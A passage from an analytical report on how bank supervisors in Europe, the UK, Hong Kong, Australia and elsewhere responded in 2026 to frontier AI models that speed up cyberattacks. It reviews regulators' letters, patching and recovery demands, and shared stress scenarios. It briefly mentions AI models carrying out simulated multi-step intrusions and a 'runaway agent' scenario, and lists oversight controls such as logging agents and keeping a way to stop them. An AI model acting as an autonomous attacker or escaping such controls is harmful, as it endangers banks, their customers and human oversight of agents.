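| 7 July | ECB | Letter to bank chief executives | Submit an action plan by 31 October |

The British statement makes the strongest claim about attackers. It says the cyber skills of current models are "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", at higher speed and lower cost, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). The claim was well supported for speed and cost, but less certain for a whole attack on a well-defended bank, because the simulated networks that models had attacked from start to finish by then had no defenders.

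In Hong Kong, the HKMA's circular *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026) reminds banks that AI misuse is an old concern. But Fintech News Hong Kong reports that the HKMA considers frontier models a step change and wants banks to check whether their layers of defence are still adequate and how well their suppliers would withstand an attack. The city's securities regulator issued a similar circular. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Hong Kong Regulators Call for Strengthened Cyber Resilience Against AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* notes that faster exploitation makes the usual timetables for patching and approving changes less effective. Banks can usefully apply this scenario by asking, for each timetable they use, what would happen if an attacker needed only a day.

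Australia's authorities followed their letters with industry roundtables and a checklist for boards. In June APRA added what Crisanto and colleagues call sovereign access risk, which most checklists lack. A bank may come to depend on a foreign AI model for its defence and then lose access to it because a foreign government restricts its use.

### The ECB's letter

The ECB's letter is the most detailed of these documents. Buch (2026), in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, writes as chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board that the new models "do not introduce entirely new risks" but greatly increase the speed and scale of existing ones. The letter relies on DORA and creates no new rules. Each bank had to submit a plan with measures, resources, responsibilities and deadlines, covering six areas:

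- protecting the systems that attackers can reach
- finding and patching flaws faster
- monitoring and AI-enabled defence
- governance, funding, training and suppliers
- layered defences and modern infrastructure
- recovery, crisis management and information sharing

Several of the letter's suggestions follow from the two changed assumptions. Because fixes will arrive faster and in larger numbers, banks should staff their IT departments for the work, allow quicker approval of urgent changes, and require the same speed in their contracts with suppliers. They should start with the equipment on the edge of the network, which outsiders can reach, and then move to cloud and internal systems. This order partly answers the ESRB's dilemma, because a bank that can't test every fix knows which ones to test first.

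Because attacks will succeed more often, Buch advises banks to assume that an intruder will get past the outer defences, and to divide their networks so that one stolen password doesn't give access to everything. She advises them to rehearse harder cases, including a very fast attack, widespread break-ins through unknown flaws, destructive malware and the failure of a cloud service. In the letter, she also tells banks to deal promptly with weaknesses that supervisors have already found, some in the 2024 stress test.

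In return, the ECB used the letter to postpone banks' yearly IT questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider adjusting other inspections, so that the specialists who handle them would have time for more urgent work. Threat analyses rarely lead a supervisor to ask for less, but doing so makes sense here if the people who can test and install fixes are short of time.

The ECB's letter doesn't specify how quickly a bank must install a critical fix or how long an intruder may go unnoticed. The UK's Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, an industry body that the Bank of England co-chairs, is more concrete. In voluntary guidance, it expects repair times to shrink from weeks to days and sometimes hours. The ECB had reason not to set a single deadline, which would suit neither an internet-facing server nor a 30-year-old accounting system, but it could still have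 set one for internet-facing servers.

The letters also deal mainly with AI as a tool for attackers. The ECB's best protection against something like the false invoice is its general advice to give each account only the access it needs. Crisanto and colleagues go further for firms that use autonomous AI themselves, calling for inventories of AI agents, logs of their actions, limits on their access to tools and data, human approval for high-impact actions, and a reliable way to stop the agents.

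### Eleven jurisdictions, one answer

Crisanto and colleagues compared responses in 11 jurisdictions: Australia, Canada, the EU, Germany, Hong Kong, Japan, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, the UK and the US. They found that financial authorities were mostly speeding up existing rules on cyber risk and operational resilience rather than writing separate regimes for AI. The common themes were boards that can decide quickly, faster patching, better recovery, attention to shared suppliers, and more information sharing. Authorities still adjusted their demands to a firm's size and complexity.

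The finding is credible as a description of what authorities had published by the summer of 2026. It also fits later documents, including the European Banking Authority's November recommendation of stronger defences and recovery planning, reported in EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026). But the comparison relies on public letters, speeches and reports, which differ in weight. The German entry rests on the BaFin president's announcement of short, targeted IT inspections and call for faster patching, the Japanese entry partly on a press conference, and the American entry on a speech and testimony by one official. A speech can look much like a letter with a deadline when each is summarised in a few lines of a table. Public documents also don't show what supervisors demand of individual banks in private, or whether the banks comply.

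The authorities weren't working independently either. The ECB's letter ends with a reading list that includes guidance from Singapore, Canada, Australia and the UK, such as the May joint statement. Agreement among 11 authorities that read each other's advice is weaker evidence than agreement among 11 separate analyses. They may all be right, but they could also all have missed the same thing.

The agreement among supervisors may not last. According to UK Finance, the Bank of England and the PRA plan to consult on managing cyber and ICT risk. The HKMA is developing a new framework for testing resilience. Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) argued in the spring that advances in AI and other technologies would require reassessing existing security strategies at least in part, which leaves room for changes beyond speeding up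 current measures.

### One scenario for several countries

A shared scenario can reduce the differences between national rules without a treaty or a common law. Suppose a bank operates in Frankfurt, London and Hong Kong, and each supervisor asks it to prove it can recover from a different attack. The bank has to run three exercises, and nobody can compare the results. If the supervisors agree on one scenario, such as a flaw in widely used login software that attackers exploit at many banks on the same day, the bank can run one exercise and give all three the same evidence. Each supervisor can still keep its own time limit for recovery.

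International bodies already work on this kind of event. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the G20 countries, discussed simultaneous disruption in a letter in August 2026. In April 2024, the G7 Cyber Expert Group ran an exercise in which authorities practised their joint response to a large cross-border cyberattack on the G7 countries' financial systems. Such an exercise forces participants to agree on details that a statement of principles can leave open, such as who calls whom first.

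The ESRB's note includes three hypothetical scenarios for a similar purpose, progressing from a local incident to disruption of the whole system. The ESRB attaches no probability to them and intends them to give authorities a common understanding of how harm could spread. They are therefore suitable for discussion but not for setting a recovery time. The three European supervisory authorities are also working with national authorities to clarify their expectations and communicate them consistently, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026).

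Countries that agree on a scenario may still be unable to require the same controls, most clearly because they lack equal access to models. On 12 June a US export control order led Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The US government later allowed about 100 vetted American organisations, including banks, to use Mythos 5, and lifted the controls on 1 July. For part of that time, a supervisor in New York could have asked a bank to search its software with the best available model, while a supervisor in Madrid could not. The ESRB wants measures that give the whole EU timely access, because access for only some countries or kinds of firm would also distort competition in the single market.

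The problem lasts longer in poorer countries. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note, that these countries depend on the same global software as rich ones but often have fewer defensive resources. They also rely more on small suppliers of custom-made applications, which can take longer to fix. A bank whose only supplier has four programmers might be unable to meet a patching deadline that a London bank can meet.

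Legal powers also differ, so the same scenario can lead to a demand in one country and a suggestion in another. The ECB supervises large banks directly and can follow up on a weak action plan. The ESRB can warn a bank but can't give it an order, and the British industry group's guidance is voluntary. The US Federal Reserve has emphasised flexibility in how banks adopt AI.

Even the definition of a frontier model varies. Crisanto and colleagues define frontier models as the most advanced currently available, while the ESRB's definition covers any advanced general-purpose model that can materially affect cyberattack or defence. Kimi K3, the downloadable Chinese model that once completed a 32-step simulated attack, would probably meet only the ESRB's definition, because better models existed. If two countries required banks to report attacks that used frontier AI but defined it differently,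 an attack with Kimi K3 might count in only one of them. Adrian and colleagues recommend consistent categories and thresholds for incident reports. It would be simpler to report how fast the attack moved, since a bank can measure that but will rarely know which model the attacker used.

### Whether the analysis adds anything

A sceptic could say that supervisors didn't need scenarios to reach these conclusions. Security specialists recommended prompt patching, restricted access and tested backups long before Mythos Preview. If scenarios about spies, criminals and a runaway agent all lead to the same advice, the advice can't depend much on the scenario.

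Evidence on current practice supports this argument. Walker (2026) reports in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* that the ECB's latest annual review found cyber and ICT deficiencies at 92% of banks, and that nearly three-quarters received poor supervisory scores. Crisanto and colleagues cite Verizon data showing that organisations fully fixed only 26% of a list of critical flaws in 2025, down from 38% in 2024. Ordinary controls could also have stopped much of the AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. On this view, supervisors should spend less time imagining attacks and more time making banks keep the commitments they have already made.

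That is good advice for a bank with a long list of old findings, but it doesn't settle how much protection to buy. As with the second check on the payments assistant, a control that costs more than it saves at today's rate of attack can be well worth buying if attacks become much more frequent. Even if such a control was always good practice, only the new scenario justifies its cost.

Scenarios also reveal conflicts between good practices. Patching quickly and testing thoroughly are both standard advice, and a checklist can recommend both even if a bank doesn't have the staff to do both. The supervisor's own rules can add to the conflict. The ESRB observes that required procedures for testing and approving changes protect stability but slow defenders down, while attackers have no such procedures.

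The ECB's November study, *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Gardó, Klaus, Pistorius and Wendelborn, 2026), also concludes that AI could favour attackers, at least in the near term, because cheap agents lower the cost of an attack while defenders pay for the best models and decide more slowly under regulation. According to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026), the study also found that Chinese models matched Mythos on simpler security tests within four months of its release. Only the most advanced models could handle harder tests. The four-month lag is at the short end of AISI's estimate for downloadable models, and it means that a two-year repair programme is too slow for the flaws that are easiest to exploit.

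The study is weaker on the frequency of attacks, and a bank couldn't use its data to estimate how much more often criminals will attack it. The records cover publicly reported attacks that had a political dimension or affected critical infrastructure, and they leave out many ransomware attacks made for money. Some of the rise in the records may also come from broader inclusion rules since February 2023.

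The IMF note gives the best reason to think beyond good practice at individual firms. Adrian and colleagues worry less about new kinds of attack than about scale, since AI could find a flaw in shared software and exploit it at many institutions at once. A bank with good patching and backups can still be unable to pay its customers because other banks have stopped sending money. The note therefore recommends exercises that combine technical failure with its financial effects, such as cash shortages and forced asset sales. It also recommends that authorities include AI-enabled scenarios in their regular monitoring of the financial system. Four Hong Kong regulators started on the groundwork in July, when they announced an exercise covering banks, brokers, insurers and pension trustees in HKMA's *Joint Circular on the Cross-Sectoral Cyber Mapping Exercise* (2026). A map of shared connections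 and suppliers would help show which failures could spread between sectors.

Adrian and colleagues still expect many existing defences to remain useful if firms strengthen and apply them on a larger scale. They don't rule out a more fundamental overhaul in the medium term, because nobody knows how far AI will develop. The FSI is less cautious and holds that the foundations of cyber resilience haven't fundamentally changed. The two positions are compatible for now, but a supervisor who accepts the IMF's caution needs to decide which events would show that faster patching and recovery were no longer enough. One might be a series of attacks that succeeded within hours against banks with no overdue fixes.

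By December the ECB was reviewing the banks' action plans, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026). The ECB has promised to compare the plans and share its conclusions with the banks. The comparison would be most useful if the ECB asked each bank how long it assumed an attacker would need to exploit a new flaw. A bank that assumed two weeks and a bank that assumed four hours might both promise "accelerated patching", but only the second would have planned for the attack described in the ECB's letter.
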